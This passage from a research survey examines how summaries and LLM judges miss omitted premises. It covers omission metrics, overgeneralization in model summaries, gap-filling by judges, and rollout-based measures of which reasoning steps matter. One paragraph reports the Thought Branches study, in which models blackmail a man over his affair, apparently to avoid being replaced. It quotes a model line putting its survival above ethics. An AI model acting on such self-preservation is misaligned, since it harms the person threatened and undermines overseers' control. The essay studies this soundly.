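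Three doctors reviewed 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with the model 80% of the time on whether the summary omitted a fact and 89.3% of the time on the fact's importance. The model had filled in some answers for them to correct, which may have raised agreement. For summaries by GPT-4, MED-OMIT scores had no significant correlation with ROUGE or BERTScore. These models are old, but the result is consistent with how ROUGE and BERTScore are calculated.

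Uniqueness comes close to logical necessity, since it measures whether the summary's reader could do without a fact. Applied to the backup log, however, it doesn't distinguish facts that can replace each other from facts that are needed together. Suppose the candidate "diagnoses" are the backup, the network and the disk. A model grouping the evidence against the backup by mechanism might put sentences 2 and 3 under "lock conflict" and sentences 4 and 5 under "recent change". Each sentence then gets 1/2. That discount makes sense for pain and swelling, which can stand in for each other. Sentences 2 and 3 can't, because the backup holding a lock explains nothing unless the job needed that lock. The formula therefore halves the weight of both premises, even though losing either one ruins the argument.

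The importance rating could still give sentence 3 enough weight if the model rates it as critical. But then the model's judgement, not the formula, has identified the load-bearing step. Schumacher and colleagues also propose comparing the diagnoses a model makes from the conversation with those it makes from the summary. That would test directly for omissions that affect the verdict, without anyone having to rate the facts.

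### Changing a fact and rescoring the summary

In a newer method, *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes a fact in the source and measures how much less probable the summary becomes, instead of searching the summary for that fact. If the summary includes the fact that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well, it should become less probable when the source reads "one half" instead. The probability of a summary with only "a large share" should fall less.

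Let *S* be a summary of *T* tokens, *X* the source and *X′* the altered source. A language model scores the fixed summary one token at a time:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(sₜ | X, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A large Δ indicates that the summary depends on the fact, and a small Δ indicates that the summary omits it. The full method averages Δ over up to three replacements, so that the result depends less on the wording of any one of them.

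Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact, and the other left it out or made it vague. They measured AUC, the chance that the method gives a higher omission score to a random summary with the fact missing or vague than to a random summary that contains it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Across four language models, AUC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825. The best competing method, an entailment check on the same facts, reached 0.640.

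When the researchers shuffled the replacements among examples, AUC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, so the method responds to the chosen fact, not just to any edit. But it also responds to wording, which may account for much of its apparent sensitivity to facts. In one case, replacing "simple" with "complex" in the source lowered the complete summary's likelihood more than that of the summary omitting the fact, as intended. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward", which barely changes the meaning, reversed the order. After the researchers subtracted the average effect of such paraphrases, AUC dropped to between 0.591 and 0.624, compared with 0.713 to 0.779 for the unadjusted version that uses one replacement per fact.

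With one replacement each, AUC also varied by type of fact. It was 0.888 for quantities, 0.766 for qualifications and 0.719 for the reasons behind decisions. Reasons matter most to an argument and had the lowest AUC, but the ranking is uncertain because each group had only 20 to 24 pairs.

A plausible explanation for this, which the experiment didn't test, is that the more strongly an omitted fact supports a conclusion the summary keeps, the more the fact can appear to be covered. Summary A never mentions what the job needs, but it keeps the conclusion that the backup caused the timeout. If sentence 3 of the log is changed to "The job does not need that lock to write," the log gives much less reason to believe that conclusion. A model sensitive to the argument would assign the conclusion a lower probability, so Δ would rise and the method would be more likely to count sentence 3 as covered.

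The reverse error is also possible. A summary could keep sentence 3 but drop sentence 2, telling its reader that the job needs a lock but not that the backup was holding it. The summary's likelihood would depend heavily on sentence 3 because it repeats that sentence's words, even though sentence 3 would no longer support anything. A summary can therefore depend on a fact without preserving its role in an inference. COVERAGE-TRACE also doesn't choose which facts to test, so someone has to suspect sentence 3 before the method is useful.

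### Findings without their limits

Consistency checks also don't detect when a summary omits an undercutter. If the backup log recorded that the disk filled up at 02:10, a summary could leave out that line and still get a perfect score, even though the line is a reason to trust the diagnosis less.

Scientific findings come with many limits of this kind, such as who took part in a trial and for how long. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts, drawn from a pool of 200, and 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles. Two experts coded a conclusion as generalized if it did any of the following:

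- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective";
- reported a result in the present tense, beyond the sample studied;
- recommended an action.

When a summary had a generalized conclusion and its source did not, they counted an overgeneralization.

In one source, weekly dulaglutide at either of two doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A strict entailment check might flag "safe". It would pass "dulaglutide improved blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes", which follows from the original even though it omits the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26 weeks. Removing a qualifier often leaves a logically weaker statement that the original still entails but that readers interpret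 more broadly.

Overall, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. For full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries from three model families with expert-written summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The expert summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

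Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalized conclusions. With a plain request for a summary, the number of summaries with generalized conclusions was 89 for Llama 3.3, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 19 for Claude 2. No Claude model differed significantly from the originals, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count was 40. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion overall.

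These rates measure how often the wording became broader, which isn't always harmful. Changing "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase" counts as an overgeneralization, though many readers would accept it. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the source had made the broader claims, not whether they were justified. The experts in their human comparison group were writing for other experts and may have been more careful than most science writers.

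How much a missing limit matters also depends on the reader. A later study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), found that laypeople judged unquantified claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" to be more generalizable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A scientist could therefore approve a summary that a lay reader will overgeneralize, and a model used as a checker may be more lenient than either.

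The problem persists in newer systems on a harder task. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied seven systems that write research reports from many documents. Their measure is also different, so the study extends the earlier work more than it replicates it. For each main conclusion in a report, one agent collects supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion. A model judge then scores how far the conclusion overstates the combined evidence, from 1 to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. At least 22% of conclusions scored that high for every system on every dataset, and for Gemini Deep Research the figure was 85% to 93%.

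The exact rates warrant some caution, because a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored that high. The design is still better suited to finding omissions than a consistency check is, since it searches the sources for what a claim leaves out. Singha Roy and colleagues note that a claim can omit important limits even when every cited document supports it.

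Part of the cause was that the agents barely read their sources. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited and relied on search results for the rest. Giving it the full documents reduced the share of materially overstated conclusions from 61% to 51%. Instructing it to match its claims to the evidence reduced the share to 44% alone, and doing both reduced it to 25%. So instructions can help, especially when the model has the text that states the limits of the evidence, although they backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study.

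A model judge can also check directly for lost caution. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist with six questions about certainty, one of which is whether a summary drops hedges such as "may" or "suggests" and so overstates a conclusion. That question would catch a missing "probably" in a diagnosis, but not the omission in Summary A, because sentence 3 contains no hedge.

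## Model judges that fill in the missing step

A language model can read a whole summary and judge whether its conclusion follows from its reasons, which word counts, embeddings and sentence-by-sentence checks can't do. But it also draws on a lot of background knowledge. In Summary A of the backup log, the backup held a database lock when the nightly job timed out. A model judge's training data probably included many examples of jobs that stalled while waiting for a lock, so it can easily supply the missing fact, that this job needed this lock, and then find the diagnosis sound.

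People also have to fill in missing steps when they read, because writers leave most warrants unstated. This is a problem when the task is to check whether the text itself contains the support. The judge may guess the missing step wrong, and even if it guesses right, it has evaluated the argument it completed rather than the one in the summary. A more knowledgeable judge can fill in more gaps, so it isn't necessarily better at finding them.

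### A rule the judges supplied

*LogicGraph*, the benchmark of puzzles with several valid proofs, contains a clear case. The premises of one puzzle include a rule of the form "if Operational and Dispensers, then Controlled". One model's solution cites this rule along with the two facts it needs, and correctly derives "Controlled". Another model's solution cites only the two facts. Without the rule,

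Operational ∧ Dispensers ⊬ Controlled

where ⊬ means "does not entail". Prover9, an automated theorem prover, rejected this step, but the model judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues call this gap-filling bias. It's an understandable mistake, because the rule was among the puzzle's premises and the conclusion was true. The judges were wrong only about whether the solution had proved it.

In Wu and colleagues' own evaluator, a language model translates each step into a formula, along with the premises that the step explicitly uses. Prover9 then checks whether the step follows from those premises, and whether the final conclusion follows from all the premises the solution used. Prover9 has no built-in facts about dispensers, so it can't fill the gap. The language model still could, by adding the missing rule to the list of premises.

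Wu and colleagues compared this evaluator and three model judges with human annotators:

| Evaluator | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, with reasoning | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Prover9, with Gemini 2.5 Flash translating | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| Prover9, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translating | 98.8% | 95.2% |

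The judges also had a reference solution, which the prover-based evaluator didn't need. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with the annotators on 71.5% of proofs as a judge, but on 95.2% when it only translated and the prover did the judging. The annotators were four graduate students who co-authored the paper. The figures cover every kind of error, not just missing premises. Some of the judges' errors came from being too strict. For example, DeepSeek rejected a valid step that concluded "not infected" from "either A or B", "if A, then not infected" and "if B, then not infected".

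Everyday arguments are harder for a prover. It would reject the diagnosis in Summary A, but also the one in the full backup log, because none of the seven sentences states the rule *w* about locks, so someone has to add it. If the translator instead adds "whatever was holding a lock when a job failed caused the failure", the prover accepts Summary A's diagnosis too. Someone still has to fill the gaps, but the prover puts the added premises in a list that a person can inspect.

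### Deleted steps and invented facts

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) measured how often judges object to a missing step. Four judges read worked solutions to school arithmetic problems and decided whether the answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some had a required step removed, and some contained an invented supporting fact. The table gives the share of solutions that each judge marked invalid.

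| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

Solutions with a deleted step therefore passed between 78.0% and 98.7% of the time. Madiraju had predicted that judges would be more lenient toward invented facts than toward gaps. The three smaller judges showed no such difference, though Qwen2.5-3B's results are weak evidence because it answered "VALID" for 148 of 150 items. The largest judge showed the opposite of the predicted pattern, catching many more invented facts than deletions, so its leniency toward deletions wasn't just a habit of approving everything. Madiraju's explanation is that a judge can spot an invented claim by looking at the claim itself, but has to reconstruct the intended derivation to notice a missing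 step.

Another of Madiraju's experiments shows how well even a small model can fill a gap. Gemma-4-E2B received chains of thought with one intermediate value missing. It still reached the right answer 41.6% of the time when the missing value came early in the chain, 77.5% when it came in the middle and 97.9% when it came late. The model did much worse when the value was wrong instead of missing, with 18.6%, 22.5% and 34.5% at the same positions.

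Models notice some gaps, particularly those that leave them unable to continue. In one problem, Jones had 14 items to sell but the text gave no price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", a model replied that it couldn't determine the total in dollars. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model answered 42 without mentioning that the original problem gave no price. Across four models, objections were 8 to 30 percentage points less common when the unsupported premise could be used in a calculation. Using a price that the questioner supplies is reasonable, as Madiraju acknowledges, but the result suggests that models look for missing support less when they have something to calculate with.

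The high pass rates for deleted steps need a similar caveat. Madiraju asked the judges whether the answer followed, not whether every step was present. Suppose a farm has 12 crates of 20 apples and sells half, and a solution goes straight to "120 sold" without calculating 240. The answer still follows from the problem without that line, so a judge is right to pass the solution. Sentence 3 of the backup log, however, reports a fact about the job that a reader can't work out from the other six sentences. An experiment that deletes calculations may therefore overstate how often judges would accept an argument that has lost a premise.

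The study also did not include solutions with known errors or a condition that required the judges to check that every step was present. Madiraju notes that both are necessary to distinguish failing to notice omissions from a general tendency to approve. The judges were small, and the largest was compressed to 4 bits, so the exact rates are weak evidence about leading models in late 2026.

### Stronger judges on harder proofs

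*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger judges on university mathematics. Five models attempted 272 problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Seven model judges graded the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed small flaws in presentation but not a failure of logic.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. GPT-5.2 Pro's overall pass rate was close to the experts', but it passed 38.0% of the proofs they failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them. Some of the flawed proofs omitted a necessary assumption. One in graph theory never addressed the requirement that the graph be connected, meaning that a path joins every pair of points. Others had false premises or invalid deductions, so the pass rates on failed proofs measure leniency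 toward bad proofs in general, not just toward omissions.

In complex analysis, the bias went the other way. DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs 0.14 and 0.15 lower on average than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts accepted routine steps in standard integrals that the judges wanted written out. A judge can therefore demand steps that experts take for granted, as well as fill in missing steps that experts would require.

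Stricter instructions did little to change the judges' grades. Gonzalez and colleagues gave the judges a second rubric that penalized advanced theorems used without derivation, but the average grade for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell only from 0.957 to 0.926. Human graders, even without the stricter rubric, often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 when a proof used an advanced theorem to skip its central derivation. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' went from 0.69 to 0.67, but this is weaker evidence because the experts had used only the original rubric, so there was no reason to expect closer agreement.

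### Scoring one step at a time

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. It seems better suited to finding gaps than a judge that gives one verdict on the whole text, but a missing step gets no score.

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) used a process reward model to compare solutions that language models wrote with and without a code interpreter. To test whether the comparison was stable, they took pairs of solutions that the reward model had judged correct, removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps at random, and scored both solutions again. The two new verdicts agreed 89%, 86% and 81% of the time, respectively.

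These figures aren't rates at which the reward model missed the deletions. Two verdicts agree if both solutions pass, but also if both fail. If each damaged solution passed with probability *p*, independently of the other, the agreement would be

p² + (1 − p)²

The agreement equals 0.81 when *p* is about 0.89 and also when *p* is about 0.11. So the same agreement could come from a reward model that overlooked most deletions or from one that rejected most of the damaged solutions. The test does serve its intended purpose of showing that the comparison between the two kinds of solution held up under small changes.

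The paper's "miss rate" is a more direct measure of missing steps. GPT-5 lists the steps of a reference solution and checks whether each one, or an equivalent, appears in the solution under review. Among solutions with the right final answer, those written without the code interpreter lacked 46.2% of the reference steps on average, and those written with it lacked 48.8%. Some of these solutions had skipped a necessary derivation, but others may have followed a different valid route, and both raise the miss rate.

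Model judges can also make the opposite error and miss steps that contribute nothing. In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) added surplus steps to correct arithmetic solutions, such as duplicates, paraphrases, circular restatements and true but irrelevant remarks. The reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B kept 83.7% of the duplicates, 87.0% of the circular steps and 89.6% of the irrelevant ones. It kept about 95% of the original steps, so its scores did little to separate useful steps from padding.

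Training partly explains this, since developers train most process reward models to reward correct steps, and a repeated true statement is still correct. But the 34-billion-parameter version of ReasonEval, another step evaluator, kept 77.8% of the duplicates even though ReasonEval has a separate score for redundancy. It did much better on irrelevant remarks, keeping only 3.3%. Lee and Yu's results show that judging whether each step is correct is different from knowing what the conclusion depends on. However, they tested specially trained evaluators rather than general models with a prompt, so their results don't show how well a leading model would find surplus steps if asked.

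### When the judge knows the answer

A judge that compares a summary with its source can detect whether both have the same conclusion. Summary A repeats the log's conclusion word for word, and this match could make the judge evaluate the reasons less strictly.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied a related effect in 237 solutions to difficult physics questions. Three leading models of the time wrote the solutions, and the errors were their own. Physicists, assisted by a structured debate between two models, labelled each final answer and the first false step, if there was one. Of the solutions, 130 had no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. Eight models then looked for errors, first without the correct answer and then with it. One of the eight, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third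 of the solutions.

When judges knew the correct answer, they flagged an average of 29.9 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. But they flagged 8.3 points fewer of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). The study therefore found no evidence that knowing the answer helped judges find faulty reasoning when the final answer was right, though 24 cases are too few to rule out a small benefit.

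Overall scores don't show this difference. Yeadon and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed. Judges given the correct answer averaged 0.796. A program that ignored the reasoning and flagged every wrong final answer would score 0.888, because it would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and pass all the sound ones.

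The researchers then told seven of the judges that a solution's own wrong answer was known to be correct. The judges flagged these faulty solutions at a rate 65.9 points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. Stronger judges were also affected. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the faulty solutions with no answer and 19.2% with the false answer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% and 26.8%. In 177 cases, a judge given no answer had located the first error exactly. In 98 of those cases, the same judge passed the solution when given the false answer.

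Giving the judges a false answer that conflicted with a sound solution had the reverse effect, raising flagging by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion. The judges therefore read the steps differently depending on whether the conclusion matched the supplied answer.

Yeadon and colleagues counted an omitted proof as an error only if it led to a false statement, so the experiment doesn't measure gap-filling. A log's conclusion also isn't guaranteed to be correct, and it may influence a judge less. But a judge that has just read a confident diagnosis in the log, and finds the same diagnosis in the summary, may check the summary less carefully for a similar reason.

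### Asking whether anything is missing

An obvious remedy is to tell the judge to look for omissions. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes such an instruction for GPT-5.4, which decides whether a mathematical proof is complete. The instruction treats a proof that omits heavy algebra as incomplete, even if the proof outlines the method. This rule settles the ambiguity in Madiraju's question, because a judge can no longer pass a proof on the grounds that a reader could work out the missing step.

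Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested completeness instructions directly in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes instead of proofs. The judges read a transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarizing it. Each flawed note was identical to a clean one except that one fact had been removed, or one had been added or altered.

A judge giving a single yes-or-no verdict flagged 9.6% of notes with an omission and 8.9% of clean notes when the prompt asked only whether the transcript supported the note. Asking about missing information as well raised these figures to 40.3% and 31.8%, so the judge flagged far more notes but was only slightly better at telling an incomplete note from a complete one. The best of eight designs asked about completeness, used a score from 0 to 10 and combined eight answers. Given both versions of a note, it scored the flawed one lower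 93.9% of the time for added or altered facts and 63.4% of the time for omissions, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

Two designs repeated with a judge from the Gemini family showed the same asymmetry, although one did better on single notes, catching 19.1% to 20.5% of omissions while flagging 0.9% to 3.6% of clean notes. The weakness may not extend to human reviewers. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted patient messages in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

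Fox and colleagues' explanation is that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to check. This differs from gap-filling, because a judge can pass an incomplete note without supplying the missing fact. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a task with no argument to complete. Models checked lists of acceptable answers for planted mistakes. After subtracting false alarms on correct lists, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for answers that didn't belong and 9 points for missing ones, and the second figure was not clearly above zero. Some of the leniency toward Summary A could therefore come from the judge failing to notice that the premise is missing, even if it never fills it in.

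Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the judge first list the facts that the transcript established, then check the note for each one. Checking each fact separately caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of clean ones. Doing everything in one prompt caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%, but still missed most of the notes with omissions. The same prompt did little better than chance on omissions when the judge could not reason before answering, so the judge seems to need to write out the list and work through it. Fox and colleagues have an interest in the subject because they use one of the judges they tested in their own commercial evaluations.

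Applied to the backup log, this method could show that Summary A lacks sentence 3 and Summary B lacks sentence 4, but it would still need a way to rank the two omissions by importance. Fox and colleagues graded facts by clinical severity. Two leading models using their own judgement barely agreed on the grades, with a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models reached 0.66 with a written rubric. A rubric for medical harm doesn't test whether a diagnosis still follows, so a comparable method for arguments would need its own rubric for missing steps.

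Neither version of the list-and-check method could detect that a fact had been removed from one part of the note if it remained in another. In one case, the researchers removed a critical finding from the record of the physical examination but left it in the doctor's overall impression, and none of the methods flagged the note. A reader of that note could still learn of the finding from the impression, whereas a reader of Summary A can only infer from its conclusion that the job needed the lock.

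## Measuring which steps a model's answer depends on

The agent in the backup log may have blamed the backup because of the lock, because a colleague had said "it's usually the backup", or because it had already settled on that answer by sentence 2. The log could read the same in all three cases, so judging the argument won't tell them apart. To find out what an answer depended on, researchers change the trace and see whether the answer changes. This measures a step's causal importance rather than its logical necessity.

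### Rollouts and advantage

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same opening can lead to different answers. To measure how much an answer depends on a step, researchers cut the trace just before the step, sample many new completions (called rollouts) from there, and count how many end in the original answer. They then repeat this with the trace cut just after the step.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, call the difference the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. Let *s* be the prompt plus everything written so far, and *a* the next step. V(s) is the chance that a rollout from *s* ends in the original answer, and Q(s, a) is that chance once the model has also written *a*. Then

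A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose 26 of 50 rollouts reach the original answer when they start before the step, and 47 of 50 when they start after it. Then V = 0.52, Q = 0.94 and the advantage is 0.42. The standard error is about 0.08, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If sentence 3 of the backup log raised the number of rollouts blaming the backup from 45 to 46 out of 50, the advantage would be 0.02 with a standard error of about 0.06, which is no evidence of an effect.

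A trace can have hundreds of steps, and some will look important by coincidence. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting jumps across the whole series of estimates. They call a step consequential if it is at least 95% probable that it changed the chance by more than 0.1.

Du and colleagues took 50 rollouts at every step of solutions to mathematics problems, mostly by small Qwen3 models. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. It later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which raised the chance from about 52% to about 94% because one coordinate did have the wrong sign. Du and colleagues say the two self-checks look equally important on the page. A careful reader might notice that the second is more specific, but many specific doubts have no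 effect on the answer.

Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of all steps in one set of solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. Often the model was likely to succeed before it had written anything. Its chance of a correct answer stayed above one half from start to finish in 24% of its responses with thinking mode off, and in 61% with it on.

A hint can also settle the answer early. Du and colleagues gave the model 100 stories in which most readers had judged the author to be in the wrong, with and without a cue suggesting otherwise. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time. The colleague's remark about the backup could work the same way, leaving every later sentence about locks with an advantage near zero.

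Advantage has a blind spot, because it compares a step with whatever the model would otherwise have written, and that is often the same step. If the model writes *a* with probability *p*, then V(s) is a weighted average of the chance after *a* and the chance after something else, so

A(s, a) = (1 − p) × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, other)]

Say the agent writes sentence 3 with probability 0.95. After writing it, the agent blames the backup 90% of the time, compared with 30% after writing anything else. The sentence makes a difference of 0.6, but its advantage is only 0.03. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model that is evaluating a logical expression and gets the right answer from any point in its trace. A step that works out part of the expression is logically necessary but has zero advantage. They don't regard this as a flaw, since we learn nothing new from the step about which answer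 the model will reach. But this means a low advantage is no reason to think a summary can safely omit the step.

### Importance is hard to read from the text

Rollouts take a lot of compute, so a model judge that could find the important steps by reading would be useful. Du and colleagues tested four judges from the Qwen family. They scored each judge by how well it ranked the rare consequential steps above the rest. Random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect judge couldn't reach 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and contain errors. To estimate a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, they used half of the rollouts to predict the labels derived from the other half.

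Larger judges beat random ranking, but the best one scored only one-ninth of the ceiling on held-out problems from the training benchmarks and one-sixth on a separate benchmark. Training the same models on rollout data helped, but unevenly. On the held-out problems, these trained critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 for responses with a wrong answer, where the ceiling was about 0.6, and only 0.065 to 0.10 for responses with a right answer. They may have scored higher on wrong responses partly because of an easy cue, since these responses often go wrong at the very end, when the model states its answer.

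Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, reached a similar result by deleting steps. They looked for a short subsequence of each trace from which the model could still reach the right answer. When the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of the steps by importance, 31% to 43% of the steps remained. Removing steps in random order gave a shorter subsequence in all ten combinations of model and dataset, with 22% to 33% remaining.

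When the same judge classified individual steps, it was right at most 60% of the time. Probes, small classifiers trained on the reasoning model's internal activations, were right at least 80% of the time. The labels came from a method that also used the model's internals, which may have favoured the probes, although Nikankin and colleagues ran a control with other labels. Both tests of judges used only mathematics problems, but they suggest that a summarizer told to keep "the important steps" can't reliably identify the causally important ones from the wording.

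### Replacing a step with something else

Before Du and colleagues' work, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had dealt with the case in which the model simply writes the same step again. They sampled 100 rollouts from before a sentence and 100 from after it, then discarded those in the first group that began with a sentence of similar meaning. What remains is a comparison between the sentence and a real alternative. They measured the difference between the two sets of answers by KL divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

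D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the share of rollouts giving answer *x* after an alternative sentence, and Q(x) is the share after the original. The measure has no sign, so it shows that a sentence changed the answers but not whether the sentence made the original answer more likely.

The choice of comparison changed which sentences looked important. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model and made it answer at once, calculations had the largest effect. When they let it continue, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more. This makes sense if a plan leads to the same calculation almost every time. They studied 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model, on problems it solved 25% to 75% of the time.

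The method judges whether two sentences mean the same thing by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, with a cut-off at the dataset's median, about 0.8. Such scores often place a sentence close to its own negation. If a rollout began with "The job does not need that lock to write", the filter could discard it as a restatement of sentence 3, even though it is the alternative worth testing. Because the cut-off is the median, about half the pairs count as similar whatever they mean. Du and colleagues add that the filter leaves few samples when the model is very likely to repeat the step. At a 95% chance of repetition, 100 rollouts yield about five alternatives.

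A removed step can also reappear later in the trace. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues resampled until a sentence's content stopped reappearing, and called the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They then measured the sentence's effect using only rollouts in which nothing similar reappeared. They tested a scenario in which models threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to avoid being replaced. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences about planning the blackmail had larger effects. An auditor would probably quote the line about survival first, so it is verdict-relevant even though it has little causal importance.

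The measured effect also depends on how researchers produce the replacement. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had effects near zero. Sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Models seem to ignore or correct text that doesn't fit, so an artificial edit can make an important step look unimportant.

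The paper *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* takes its definitions from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Sufficiency belongs to a whole chain. It is the probability that, where the model had gone wrong, giving it this chain would have produced the correct answer. Necessity belongs to a single step. It is the probability that, where the model was right, corrupting the step and regenerating everything after it would have made the answer wrong. If the full chain always leads to the correct answer, the probability that a step is both necessary and sufficient reduces to

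PNS = 1 − P(correct answer | step corrupted, later steps regenerated)

If 30 of 100 corrupted chains still end correctly, PNS is 0.7. The paper requires the regenerated steps to differ in meaning from the originals, to keep the old content from coming back. In practice, a second model scores each new chain for coherence and logical integrity as well as for its answer. A chain that gets the right answer by bad logic can therefore raise the step's PNS, so the estimate mixes causal importance with a judgement about validity. The definitions also refer to the correct answer, so they can't identify the step that led a model to a wrong diagnosis.

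### Deleting one step at a time

The cheapest test is to delete a sentence and ask the model for its answer again. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, did this through commercial interfaces for 16 models. They also showed the model each step on its own, to see whether that was enough to recover the original answer. Some of their results on medical exam questions were:

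| Model | Steps whose deletion changed the answer | Steps that recovered the answer alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.2% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0% | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 22.1% | 41.6% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 73.2% | 24.1% | 26.2% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is a share of steps, not questions, and covers 486 questions with an average of 5.8 steps each. Basu and Chakraborty call this kind of reasoning decorative.

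By the same standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nemotron-Ultra would be the models that really use their steps. Their low accuracy makes that conclusion risky, because a program that misreads answers can produce the same pattern.

 

Something similar happened in the study itself. With an early version of the answer-reading program, Claude Opus scored 27% on a task of sorting news by topic, and 73% of its steps looked necessary. After a correction, its accuracy rose to 86% and the share of necessary steps fell to 3.5%. Misreading can't explain every high figure, however, because a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had 83.1% necessary steps on the same task with 80.4% accuracy.

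The low figures may understate how much a model depends on a step, because the question stays in the prompt and the model can work out a deleted step again without writing it down. In one arithmetic problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, and she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. Without the subtraction step, a small model answered $32, while Claude Opus still answered $18. Deleting the step doesn't show whether Opus had ignored it in the first place or subtracted again.

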